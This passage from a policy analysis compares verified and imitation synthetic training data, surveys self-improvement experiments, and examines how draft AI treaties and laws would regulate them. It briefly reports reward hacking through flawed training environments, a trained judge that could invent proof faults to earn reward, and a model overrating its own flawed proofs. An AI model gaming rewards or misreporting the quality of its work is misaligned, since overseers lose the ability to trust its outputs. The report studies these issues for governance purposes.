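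Suppose the true value is 2, the verifier's value is 2.3, and a model trained on a little real data starts with an estimate of 1.5. If each round closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 2.3, the model's estimates are 1.66, 1.79, 1.89, 1.97 and 2.04. After five rounds the model is almost exactly right and much more accurate than its verifier. Further rounds move it away from the truth and toward 2.3, and a stricter filter changes only how fast it gets there. Its final error is 0.3, which is smaller than the 0.5 it started with but much larger than its error after five rounds. If the verifier's value were 3, the model would finish worse than it began.

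Early gains come from reducing random error. A small real data set gives a noisy estimate, and discarding implausible points removes some of the noise but adds the verifier's bias. Without a verifier, nothing pulls the estimate in any direction, so more synthetic data can at best keep the errors from growing.

Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. They trained a small generator on 500 handwritten digits, then used a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits to select the most realistic tenth of its output. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on the 60,000 digits. The verifier had thus passed on much of what it learned from images the generator never saw. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving earlier or got worse.

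Language models are much more complicated than linear regression, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single "true" model of language to approach. If the result does carry over, how far the student can improve depends on what the verifier can recognise. Lean can verify correct proofs that nobody has found yet, and the rules of Go determine the winner of games that nobody has played, so a student can become far more capable than the people who wrote those rules. When the verifier is a model, repeated training moves the student toward whatever that model tends to accept, including wrong answers.

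### When judging is easier than producing

A model can usefully judge its own work only if it is better at recognising correct answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure this in *Mind the Gap* with the generation–verification gap. This is how much the accuracy of a model's answers rises when they are filtered or reweighted by the judge's scores. For a single problem and a judge that only accepts or rejects, the gap is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus p, the share correct before filtering. It is positive whenever the judge accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. In the earlier example, where a filter raised the share of correct solutions from 5% to 34%, the gap is 29 percentage points.

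Song and colleagues had models from several families write 128 answers to each question and then judge them. On school and competition mathematics, small models had almost no gap or a negative one, while larger models mostly had gaps of a few points. As a share of the room left for improvement, the gap grew steadily with pre-training compute, at least when the judge wrote out its reasoning and gave a score.

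The gap practically disappeared on factual questions, because a model that doesn't remember a fact can't recognise the right answer either. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers added 0.3 points or less.

A model gains from judging its own solutions only if judging is easier than solving for that particular model. Checking a completed sudoku grid takes much less work than filling one in, yet on small 4 × 4 puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 2% and gained nothing from judging its own solutions. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9%, and 26% of the solutions it accepted were correct. Song and colleagues suspect that smaller models have seen plenty of checked mathematics in pre-training but few checked sudokus.

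They also trained models on the answers the models had accepted, and repeated the process. Within two or three rounds the gap fell almost to zero, at about the same rate in models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models solved more problems within a few attempts, but fewer within many attempts. This may be because a model fails to recognise correct answers that it rarely gives, so the filter removes them.

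### Sharpening

A model that gets no information from outside can still improve for a short time if it is trained to give the answers it already rates most highly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. The rating can be a score that the model writes when asked to judge an answer, or the probability it assigns to the whole answer.

These highly rated answers can be hard to find by ordinary sampling. Suppose a model begins a solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. Method A leads to ten different final answers with equal probability, so each has a probability of 6%. Method B leads to the same answer nine times out of ten, so that answer has a probability of 36%. If the model chooses the most probable step each time, it starts with A and misses the 36% answer. Computing the probability of a given answer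 is easy, but no efficient method is known for finding the most probable answer in the worst case. Training on the highest-rated of many samples does this search once and stores the result in the model.

Sharpening therefore doesn't violate the data processing inequality. It adds no information about the task and only makes information already in the model easier to extract. Huang and colleagues prove that, for methods that learn only by sampling from the starting model, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the average of 1/π, where π is the model's probability of giving the best-rated answer. If the model gives that answer once in a thousand attempts, the method needs on the order of a thousand attempts per problem. In theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes need fewer attempts.

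Using a model's own probabilities to select answers works only where more probable answers are more likely to be correct. Huang and colleagues found that choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat the usual step-by-step choice across seven models and six tasks. In the eigenvalue experiment, the network's 50 leading candidates included one within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of the matrices, but the most probable candidate was that accurate for only 19.2%. Feng and colleagues conclude that this network needed an outside verifier because it could produce good answers but not identify them.

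### A judge trained on expert grades

DeepSeek built the most elaborate system of this kind for proofs in ordinary language, which have no final number to check against an answer key. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. They then used reinforcement learning to train a judge to list the faults in a proof and score it. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the judge's score and the expert's.

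This left a loophole, because the judge could give a bad proof the right score while inventing faults. So mathematicians also graded the judge's critiques, and the researchers trained a second judge on those grades to check whether the alleged faults were real. Adding the second judge's verdict to the first judge's reward raised the critiques' average quality score from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second judge, without making the proof scores less accurate.

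The proof-writing model was then trained to earn high scores from the judge. It also had to assess each of its own proofs, and 24% of its reward depended on how honest and accurate the assessment was. As its proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the judge needed new training examples. In the last two rounds, software supplied all the labels. The judge wrote many independent critiques of each proof, and the second judge checked every alleged fault. A proof with enough confirmed faults got the lowest score the judge had given it, and a proof with none got full marks. The system discarded unclear cases.

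Using a great deal of computation on each problem, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the system's own verifier. However, Shao and colleagues did not report how the starting model performed with the same amount of search, so the results do not show how much the training contributed.

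The experts' grades were the basis for judging proofs. Before the researchers trained it to assess itself, the proof-writing model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. The last two rounds used automatic labels, which shows that training can continue without new expert grades, at least for a while. In quality checks, these labels agreed well with the experts, but Shao and colleagues give no false positive rate.

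### A model that filters its own answers

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) removed the experts. They gave Qwen3 models tens of thousands of mathematics, science and programming questions without answers. Each model wrote eight solutions per question and then checked each solution in three stages. First it guessed the question from the solution and compared the guess with the original. Then it looked for errors of fact or logic, and finally it judged whether the solution was correct. It repeated each stage five times and kept only solutions that passed every check.

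The table shows the average gain on two tests per subject, in percentage points on a single attempt.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

Without the filter, training on its own programs made Qwen3-4B worse on both programming tests. Unfiltered programs helped in Apple's study, and the different sampling settings and questions may explain the conflict. The form of the check also mattered. Simply asking the model whether each solution was correct gave a gain of 4.9 points in mathematics, compared with 8.4 for the three stages.

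Lee and Liang used a little outside information. They started from curated questions and used benchmarks with known answers to choose which saved version of each model to report. The models had also been through earlier post-training, which may have given them much of their ability to check answers. The gains are consistent with sharpening, and they come from one round of filtering and training. Given what Song and colleagues found, further rounds would probably add less.

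### A judge that learns from reference solutions

A model that cannot find the flaw in a plausible solution often can when it is also shown a correct one. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used this to train a verifier. They showed one copy of Qwen3-8B the reference solution and trained a second copy, which did not see it, to produce the same critiques. They also rewarded the second copy for correctly judging whether the final answer was right.

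The trained judge then criticised Qwen3-8B's solutions over up to 20 rounds of revision. On hard problems, the final success rate was 27.4%, compared with 20.6% with an untrained copy as the judge. On problems that the model had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, the success rate was 5.5%, about twice the rate with the untrained judge. The untrained judge's scores rose from round to round while the solutions stopped improving. Rewarding the judge only for correct verdicts helped little, so the reference solutions were important for learning what to criticise.

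Wu and Raghunathan then used the judge to train the model that writes the solutions. They started from a version that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR and rewarded it for reaching the right answer after revision. Its first attempts at the hard problems, tested without the judge, also improved, from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of additional RLVR without the critiques gave no gain.

They also repeated the training without any reference solutions, so that the model criticised itself. The table combines both groups of problems.

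| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With the model's own critiques | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With the trained judge's critiques | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the gain remained. The critiques helped the model find solutions, but the answer key still determined the reward in every row, so this is not evidence that a model can improve using only its own judgement.

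### From proof checkers to self-judgement

These cases extend a scale that begins with formal proof. The table places the main kinds of verifier on it, roughly in order.

| Verifier | What it can wrongly accept | Source of outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Almost nothing, but the statement may not mean what its author intended | The rules of logic |
| Answer key | Lucky guesses, and right answers from faulty reasoning | The people or programs that worked out the answers |
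| Test suite | Programs that fail only on untested inputs | The people who wrote the tests, and the computer that runs the program |
| Simulator | Actions that work only in simulated physics | The physical laws and measurements built into it |
| Model trained as a judge | Errors too subtle for it to notice | Expert grades or reference solutions |
| The model's own judgement | Errors that it makes and cannot recognise | None, apart from the choice of questions |

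The order is only approximate. Tests for a simple program can be more reliable than an answer key for multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek's judge reads every step of a proof, so it can be stricter than an answer key. Verifiers that bring in more outside information don't always have fewer false positives, either. A model's own judgement may be very accurate on easy arithmetic, although it brings in nothing new. A badly written test suite lets many faulty programs through despite bringing in plenty of human knowledge.

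At the lower end of verifier quality, there is no sharp boundary between verified data and imitation data. A filter's contribution depends on the ratio f/τ. When the ratio is zero, the filter removes every error, and when it is one, filtering has the same effect as choosing at random. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, a language model that filtered mathematics solutions had a ratio of at most about a fifth. In the news experiment, Llama-3's selections were no better than random, although the procedure looked just like one that works. The ratio can also differ between tasks for the same judge, as it did for Song and colleagues' models between mathematics and trivia.

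Sharpening makes verified data even harder to distinguish from imitation data. Huang and colleagues point out that sampling at a low temperature also roughly favours a model's most probable answers. A developer could have a model write 64 solutions and keep the one with the highest probability, or lower the temperature and keep whatever comes out. The two training sets might be nearly identical. By the definitions used here, though, the first is verified data, because the model's own rating could have rejected a wrong solution, and the second is imitation data.

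## How draft treaties, laws and laboratory proposals would treat each kind of data

Draft treaties do not yet distinguish verified data from imitation data. The three drafts compared here restrict research based on its effect on AI systems, or training based on the computing power it uses. Small differences in wording determine which rule applies to a synthetic dataset, and how strictly.

### Two versions of a research ban

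The draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the broadest wording. Article VIII restricts "improvements to the methods used to create frontier models" if they would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop or use. Article II lists "data curation, data generation" among these methods, alongside model architectures and reinforcement learning algorithms. Having a model write 64 solutions is data generation, and discarding the wrong ones is data curation. Prompting is outside the definition because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

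The research restrictions have no minimum size for an improvement and no exemption for narrow applications, so they would cover a new filter that raised a test score by half a point. An international body would sort restricted research into a banned category and a controlled category, which governments would allow but monitor.

The ban applies to improving a method, so it covers research into better ways to choose among solutions. Filtering solutions against an answer key, as many developers already do, isn't restricted research, although the treaty's limits on training may still apply. In practice the two activities overlap, because a laboratory that trains many models on filtered data will learn which filters work best.

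The November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues appears to be a later version of the same text. Its list of methods is identical, including the words about data, but its research ban no longer refers to the list. The ban instead covers improvements to methods for training general-purpose systems if they would "significantly increase" the systems' capabilities "toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed to develop them. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or scientific discovery, is exempt unless it advances general cognitive capabilities toward superintelligence.

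Methods of producing training data can still fall under this ban, but only if their effect is large. That leaves a gap, because small improvements add up. Ten improvements that each cut the computing needed by a tenth would together cut it by about 65%, close to the threefold yearly reduction that worries the drafters. Scher and colleagues are stricter in their commentary than in the agreement, writing that the ban would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". But a government accused of permitting a small improvement could point to the word "significantly" in the agreement itself.

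The agreement offers two ways to close the gap. First, if waiting would pose a security risk, the head of its technical body can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approves it. Second, training runs above 10^22 operations may use only techniques on an approved list. A new way of filtering data that isn't on the list would therefore be barred from those runs, whether or not it has a significant effect.

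### A treaty that caps computing power

Miotti's (2023) draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance that makes AI more capable or reduces the computing, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced systems. STaR and most of the other methods described so far would fit this definition. But the term has no legal effect, because no article that imposes a duty uses it.

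The draft restricts computing power. It bans systems above 10^24 operations and regulates those between 10^21 and 10^24. Governments would review the limits every year, since Miotti expects dangerous systems to need less computing as algorithms improve. A better way of producing training data would therefore lead to a lower cap rather than a ban on the research behind it. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the upper limit would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^21 in a little over six years to give the same protection, or in three years if it fell tenfold each year. The draft also bans human-level AI, however little computing it uses.

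### Four methods under the three drafts

The table assumes that researchers develop each method for the first time while the treaty is in force, at the scale of the original experiment. The second column gives rough figures for the new training, excluding the training of any existing model that the researchers started from.

| Method | Operations | Book treaty | November 2025 agreement | 2023 compute cap |
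|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of ChatGPT | 10^19 | Restricted if it improves on earlier methods | Probably allowed | Regulated |
| STaR | below 10^20 | Restricted | Doubtful | Regulated |
| AlphaGeometry | 5 × 10^21 | Doubtful | Probably exempt | Regulated |
| AlphaProof | at least 10^25 | Probably restricted | Research doubtful, training run probably prohibited | Prohibited |

The 2023 draft regulates the first two because it measures the computing "required to develop" a system, which presumably includes the base model's original training. For GPT-J, the model used in STaR, that training took roughly 1.4 × 10^22 operations on about 400 billion tokens. The November 2025 agreement counts further training of a model that already existed separately, as post-training. STaR's post-training would use far fewer than 10^22 operations, and nobody would have to approve or monitor the run.

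Imitation is a doubtful case because it takes little computing only if the teacher already exists. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times their limit. One pass of a 32-billion-parameter student through R1's 800,000 samples takes about 8 × 10^20, nearly 5,000 times less, not counting the student's own pre-training. (Most of those samples were verified, but training on unchecked ones would have taken just as much computing.) This is a dramatic reduction in computing only if the count excludes the teacher, because distillation adds to the computing used to train it. The agreement also addresses progress toward superintelligence, and a student that only approaches an existing teacher makes none. A regulator would therefore probably allow most imitation under the agreement.

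STaR is harder to classify because its importance became clear only later. It can train a general-purpose model on any subject that has an answer key, but GPT-J still failed most school word problems after this training. In 2022, few reviewers would have called this a step toward superintelligence. RLVR, which relies on the same kind of feedback, later produced models such as DeepSeek-R1. A ban based on how far research advances AI therefore requires someone to predict where the research will lead. The book treaty avoids this problem by restricting every improvement, but it also restricts a great deal of research that leads nowhere.

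AlphaGeometry's language model is small and only suggests points for geometry problems, so it is hardly a frontier model. However, *Article II* describes its covered methods broadly enough to include the way AlphaGeometry generates data. Another clause of *Article VIII* restricts research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning", which could cover AlphaGeometry's hand-written symbolic engine and would apply even more clearly to HAGeo, which has no neural network. AlphaGeometry probably counts as an application to scientific discovery under the November 2025 agreement. The method needs a new engine for each field, so it can't directly improve general-purpose models, which supports this reading.

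AlphaProof is also a mathematics program, but its method, reinforcement learning against a checker, works wherever a checker exists. Other developers have used the method to train general language models, so research on AlphaProof could lose the exemption even if the program only ever proved theorems. The size of its training run may matter more. A run of 10^25 operations would be ten times the limit and could go ahead only if the technical body granted an exception for an activity it considered safe.

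The published settings imply that the first stage of AlphaProof's training took roughly 2.7 × 10^23 operations, which is below the limit. Much of the remaining computation went into searching for proofs, so the run might be legal if regulators didn't count operations spent on search.

### How much computing goes into generating data

If a model uses N parameters for each token, generating a token takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, 2N to process the token and 4N to calculate how to adjust each parameter.

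Suppose a developer keeps a share r of the tokens that a model generates and trains a model of the same size on them once. Each kept token requires 1/r generated tokens, so it costs 2N/r to produce and 6N to train on. Generation's share of the total is

(2/r) / (2/r + 6) = 1 / (1 + 3r).

If the developer keeps one token in 100, generation takes 200N operations and training takes 6N, so generation accounts for about 97% of the total.

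| Share of tokens kept | Generation's share of all operations | Total, as a multiple of training alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 33% | 50% | 2 |
| 5% | 87% | 7.7 |
| 1% | 97% | 34 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 334 |

If a cap of 10^24 operations did not count those used to generate data, a developer who keeps 1% of the generated tokens could use 3.4 × 10^25 operations in total. The cap would be least effective on problems the teacher rarely solves, because a filter discards the most data there.

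Generation's share depends on the setup. At r = 1%, it falls to 92% with three training passes instead of one, or to 77% with a teacher a tenth of the student's size. If a second model of the same size reads and judges every attempt, generation and judging together take 98.5%. In RLVR, rejected attempts also update the model, so generation takes only about 25% if every attempt goes through training. A cap that excludes generation would be much stricter on RLVR than on filtering, although both methods learn from the same verdicts.

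The wording of the November 2025 agreement makes this difference larger. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", with reinforcement learning and repeated self-play as examples. In RLVR, one process alternates between generating attempts and updating the model, so both parts probably count. In expert iteration, a developer can generate a million solutions one week and train on the accepted ones the next. Generating the solutions looks like ordinary use of an existing model, which the agreement allows. The book treaty's definition has the same weakness. Miotti defines compute to include the computing power used to run models as well as train them, which makes it easier to count generation towards a limit.

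Counting operations is a poor way to measure how much AlphaGeometry's training data, which a symbolic engine derived, contributed to the model. Even if each processor performed ten billion operations per second, the engine's 7 million processor-hours would come to only about 2.6 × 10^20 operations, a twentieth of what it took to train the language model. Most of these were probably logical steps, not the floating-point arithmetic that the treaties measure.

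### Laws in Europe and New York

The European Union's AI Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic data toward a model's total. Recital 111, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the law, includes the computing used for all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models follow the same approach. If the total exceeds 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its developer has additional duties.

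Rejected attempts should count under this wording, because producing them is part of generating the data. In the running example, generating the 64 solutions takes the same amount of computing whether the developer trains on all of them or only on the three correct ones. Training on only three takes less computing, so the developer who filters has a slightly lower total under the European count, even though the filtered data may produce the better student. The recital also doesn't mention the computing used to train the teacher, which may be the largest amount involved in producing an imitation student.

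New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made from them by "knowledge distillation" if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. California's definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation, so the amended law may not include the distillation clause.

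The bill defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Read literally, this may not cover a student that surpasses its teacher, since a much better model's capabilities are neither similar nor equivalent. A court might still include it, because the clause exists to stop developers from escaping the law by using a smaller model, and a better student is more concerning than an equal one. The definition might also exclude the models that imitated ChatGPT, because they were too weak to have similar capabilities.

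The definition would not cover most of the cases described so far. STaR's teacher and student are the same size. The students that learned from Gemini 1.5 Flash or a small Gemma model had weaker teachers, and at least the Gemma teacher was smaller than its student. RLVR is not supervised learning, and AlphaGeometry's engine is not a larger AI model in any ordinary sense. The definition does fit a small model trained on R1's solutions, which came close to its teacher but did not surpass it. A law written this way would cover cheap copies of larger models but leave out most of the methods by which a student can surpass its teacher.

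Thresholds of 10^26 operations may also exclude more models than legislators expected. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, including models that advanced the frontier. If his figure leaves out the compute used to generate training data, some of these models might cross the threshold under a count like Europe's, which includes it.

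### A limit on pretraining loss

Developers have begun to discuss a limit that doesn't depend on computing power. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is calculated by averaging the loss described earlier over tokens and taking the exponential. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The proposal applies to the base model, before any reinforcement learning.

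Pachocki argues that other AI development techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Sceptics of RLVR similarly hold that it mainly brings out abilities the base model already has. If that is right, a limit on pretraining loss would restrict the source of those abilities.

Each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

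A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they came almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

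Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's losses and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but identified three drawbacks to a limit based on loss. The main one is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

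| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. In Kaplan's view, a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability, but a high loss doesn't rule out greater ability. In an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less accurately than a weaker network did.

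These figures are consistent with the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes use of what a model learned in pre-training, because a model that used its existing knowledge more reliably would also score higher at the same loss. But the practical problem for a limit remains, because o3 can do things that GPT-4o can't do reliably, wherever the ability came from.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure by changing training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A developer could then stay within the limit while giving up almost no capability. Even without cheating, losses are hard to compare between companies because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

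The remaining drawback is that an agreement limiting only pre-training gives developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, meaning tasks with rewards attached, and 凤凰网 reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. Flawed environments, like weak software tests, can allow reward hacking. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the time gained by a limit to find better ways to train models.

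A loss limit would not directly stop any of the four methods in the earlier table. STaR and the imitation of ChatGPT start from finished base models. AlphaGeometry's model learned only formal geometry, so it would predict ordinary text or code too badly to come near the limit. AlphaProof's reinforcement learning came after its pre-training. The stage at which a developer uses the data matters more than whether the data was verified. A million accepted Lean proofs could lower the measured loss if the developer mixed them into pre-training, but would not affect it if the developer used them only afterward.

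Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. Faisal lists the additions: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan links these to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that laboratories wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. A capability score would reflect gains from both verified and imitation data, but only after a developer had trained the model.

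Lorica attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, but that stage involves more than answer keys and software tests, so the gap does not measure the effect of verified data alone. As Kaplan notes, reinforcement learning also teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and developers generally rely on human preferences or another model's judgement to train those qualities. A cap on all reinforcement learning would therefore also limit training meant to make models safer.

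## Whether restrictions should treat the two kinds of data differently

Scher suggests three ways for an agreement to limit synthetic data. It could cap the amount that developers use, restrict which models may write it, or confine it to certain subjects. None of these limits depends on whether anyone checked the data. Writers on research restrictions have said little about whether checking should matter, so much of the argument on either side has to rely on the training experiments.

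### The case for a distinction

Methods that can take a model past every existing system are the greatest threat to an agreement meant to stop AI from becoming more capable. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every existing Go system using only the rules and its own games, while the models that imitated ChatGPT and R1 stayed behind their teachers. If this pattern holds, verified data can raise the highest existing level of capability, while imitation mostly gives more people access to it. This argument does not appear in any of the treaty drafts, though it follows fairly directly from the experiments.

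A second argument builds on Barnett, who writes that research restrictions should ideally target only work that increases general AI capabilities, so that people keep the benefits of AI that isn't catastrophically dangerous. He does not apply this to synthetic data, but it extends easily. A company does not advance frontier AI by distilling a large model into a cheap one that answers customers' questions, or by having a model invent patient records to test a database. A rule aimed at verified data would not restrict either activity, but a cap on all synthetic data might.

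*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives a reason to pay attention to synthetic data in general. Leading models had trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, out of an estimated world stock of 300 trillion, and developers were already reporting trouble finding enough good data. Synthetic data lets a company use computing power to make more. Caputo does not separate checked data from unchecked, but the experiments on model collapse suggest that developers need to check the data to keep using this method.

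### Objections to the distinction

A rule that covered only verified data would leave out models that surpass their teachers by imitation, as happened in the chess experiment. Defenders of the rule can reply that most such gains come from removing errors that vary between attempts or between teachers, and that the gains stop when the remaining errors are shared. This reply is less convincing for Noisy Student, a record-breaking image classifier, although that model also learned from human labels. Both arguments are inferences from experiments. They suggest that such a rule would miss some progress, but there is no example so far of imitation alone taking a language model past every existing system.

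A more damaging objection is that most training pipelines mix the two kinds of data. About three-quarters of the samples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller models had passed a check, and the rest included ordinary writing and conversation. A regulator could simply treat every mixed data set as verified, but the rule would then cover much of what leading developers do, and the distinction would lose the narrowness that made it attractive. A better reply is to regulate the training process instead of the data set, based on whether a verifier's results are repeatedly used to update the model. This works for RLVR and expert iteration, where developers deliberately build a large training loop around the verifier. It doesn't settle how to treat a single round of training on filtered data, or filters so weak that they have almost no effect. This objection and the replies to it are also inferred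 from how developers build their data sets.

One objection to restrictions is that verifiers are also useful for making software safe and for doing mathematics. A fairly good reply, which the experiments support, is that a restriction on training need not restrict checking. Mathematicians could still run their proofs through Lean, and companies could still test their programs. But future models would improve more slowly at writing proofs and secure code. A broadly worded rule would also count the models that act as judges in safety training as verifiers, so the drafters would have to limit it to checks of correctness or exempt safety training explicitly.

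The last objection, which is published, challenges the assumption that spreading a capability matters less than raising it. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few, and that the weights of the largest open models fill only about a terabyte. He considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Scher likewise wants to stop the spread of models that can do AI research, along with the algorithms and data behind them. This objection applies to imitation because it is one of the cheapest ways to spread a capability.

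Rules on releasing and securing models would arguably deal with this danger more directly than rules on data. The proposed halt also lets people keep running existing models because its drafters do not consider them catastrophically dangerous, and copying a safe model should add little risk. But Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that somebody could modify into a dangerous one. Imitation can make that modification easier, because a model learns little through RLVR from problems it never solves, and a student that has copied a strong teacher solves more of them. A rule on verified data would restrict the RLVR step but leave the imitation step open. That may be enough if inspectors can see the RLVR step, but imitation can still contribute to the danger even if it doesn't take the student past its teacher.

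### Five possible rules

The table compares five rules that an agreement could adopt. Some already have published precursors, but the comparison is an inference from the cases.

| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss | Whom it would burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit on all synthetic data | Both kinds, including cheap copies of strong models | Small data sets with a large effect | Anyone who uses a model to write training data |
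| A ban on verifier-driven training of general-purpose models | RLVR and expert iteration in leading models | Specialised systems and gains from imitation | Leading developers, including those working on secure code |
| An outcome test comparing student with teacher | Any method that produces a large measured gain | Abilities that nobody tests | Developers who improve a weak model without advancing the frontier |
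| Controls on verifiers and training environments | Large private collections of tasks with rewards | Public tools, and tasks that models create for themselves | Mathematicians and software testers, if the controls are broad |
| Exemptions by domain | Work on general abilities, and on code if the exemption leaves it out | Skills that carry over from an exempt field | Researchers in fields without an exemption |

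The quantity of synthetic data is a poor guide to its effect, which weakens the case for a single limit, even though that is the easiest rule to state. The R1 samples that turned small open models into strong mathematical reasoners came to 4.3 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the total for a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens. A rule that allowed 1% of that model's training text to be synthetic would permit 35 times as much. A limit low enough to block the R1 samples would also block many harmless uses.

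The ban on verifier-driven training most closely matches the reason for treating the two kinds of data differently, but it depends on how two terms are defined. "General-purpose" has to include a model trained mainly on code but used for all kinds of tasks. "Verifier" has to include an answer key and probably a trained judge, but not a filter that removes duplicates or insults.

An outcome test avoids both definitions by measuring the result, though it is hard to choose what to compare a new model with. STaR's students easily beat their teachers, but the teachers were the same weak model, and the students were still far behind other systems. Comparing each new model with the best approved model would be more useful because it would detect gains at the frontier. However, that test would have little to do with the data and would in effect be a limit on capability.

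Test scores are also noisy. Suppose a teacher solves 60% of a 500-problem benchmark and its student solves 65%. If the two results are independent, the margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 6 points. The margin would be somewhat smaller if both models tended to solve the same problems, but a regulator could still have trouble proving a violation. The test also takes place only after training, and Barnett warns that once a dangerous model exists, a government may be unable to convince others that it has deleted every copy.

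Controls on training environments have some published support. Scher mentions high-quality environments as an example of data that AI companies could secure against theft or leaks. For other sensitive data, Caputo suggests that a government or private body could hold the data, give vetted researchers access, and track how they use it. This could work for a large private collection of environments, but not for Lean or a Python interpreter, which anyone can download. An answer key may be only a few kilobytes long, which makes it easy to copy. Models can also build their own tasks, as they did in Absolute Zero and in the experiments on breaking and repairing software.

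The November 2025 agreement already makes exemptions by domain, for medical diagnosis and similar applications. Scher gives an example of the opposite approach, which restricts one domain. It would limit code to 5% of a model's training tokens and require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research. The example singles out code because AI research consists largely of programming. But skills transfer between domains, as Absolute Zero's did from Python to mathematics, so exempting one subject may allow progress in another.

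### AlphaProof and a mixed code pipeline under each rule

AlphaProof is a specialised system trained almost entirely against a proof checker. A more typical case would be a developer who wants a general-purpose model to write better software and trains it in three stages:

1. A stronger model writes 500,000 solutions to programming tasks, and the student trains on them as they are.
2. The student makes 16 attempts at each of 50,000 new tasks, and trains on the programs that pass the tests.
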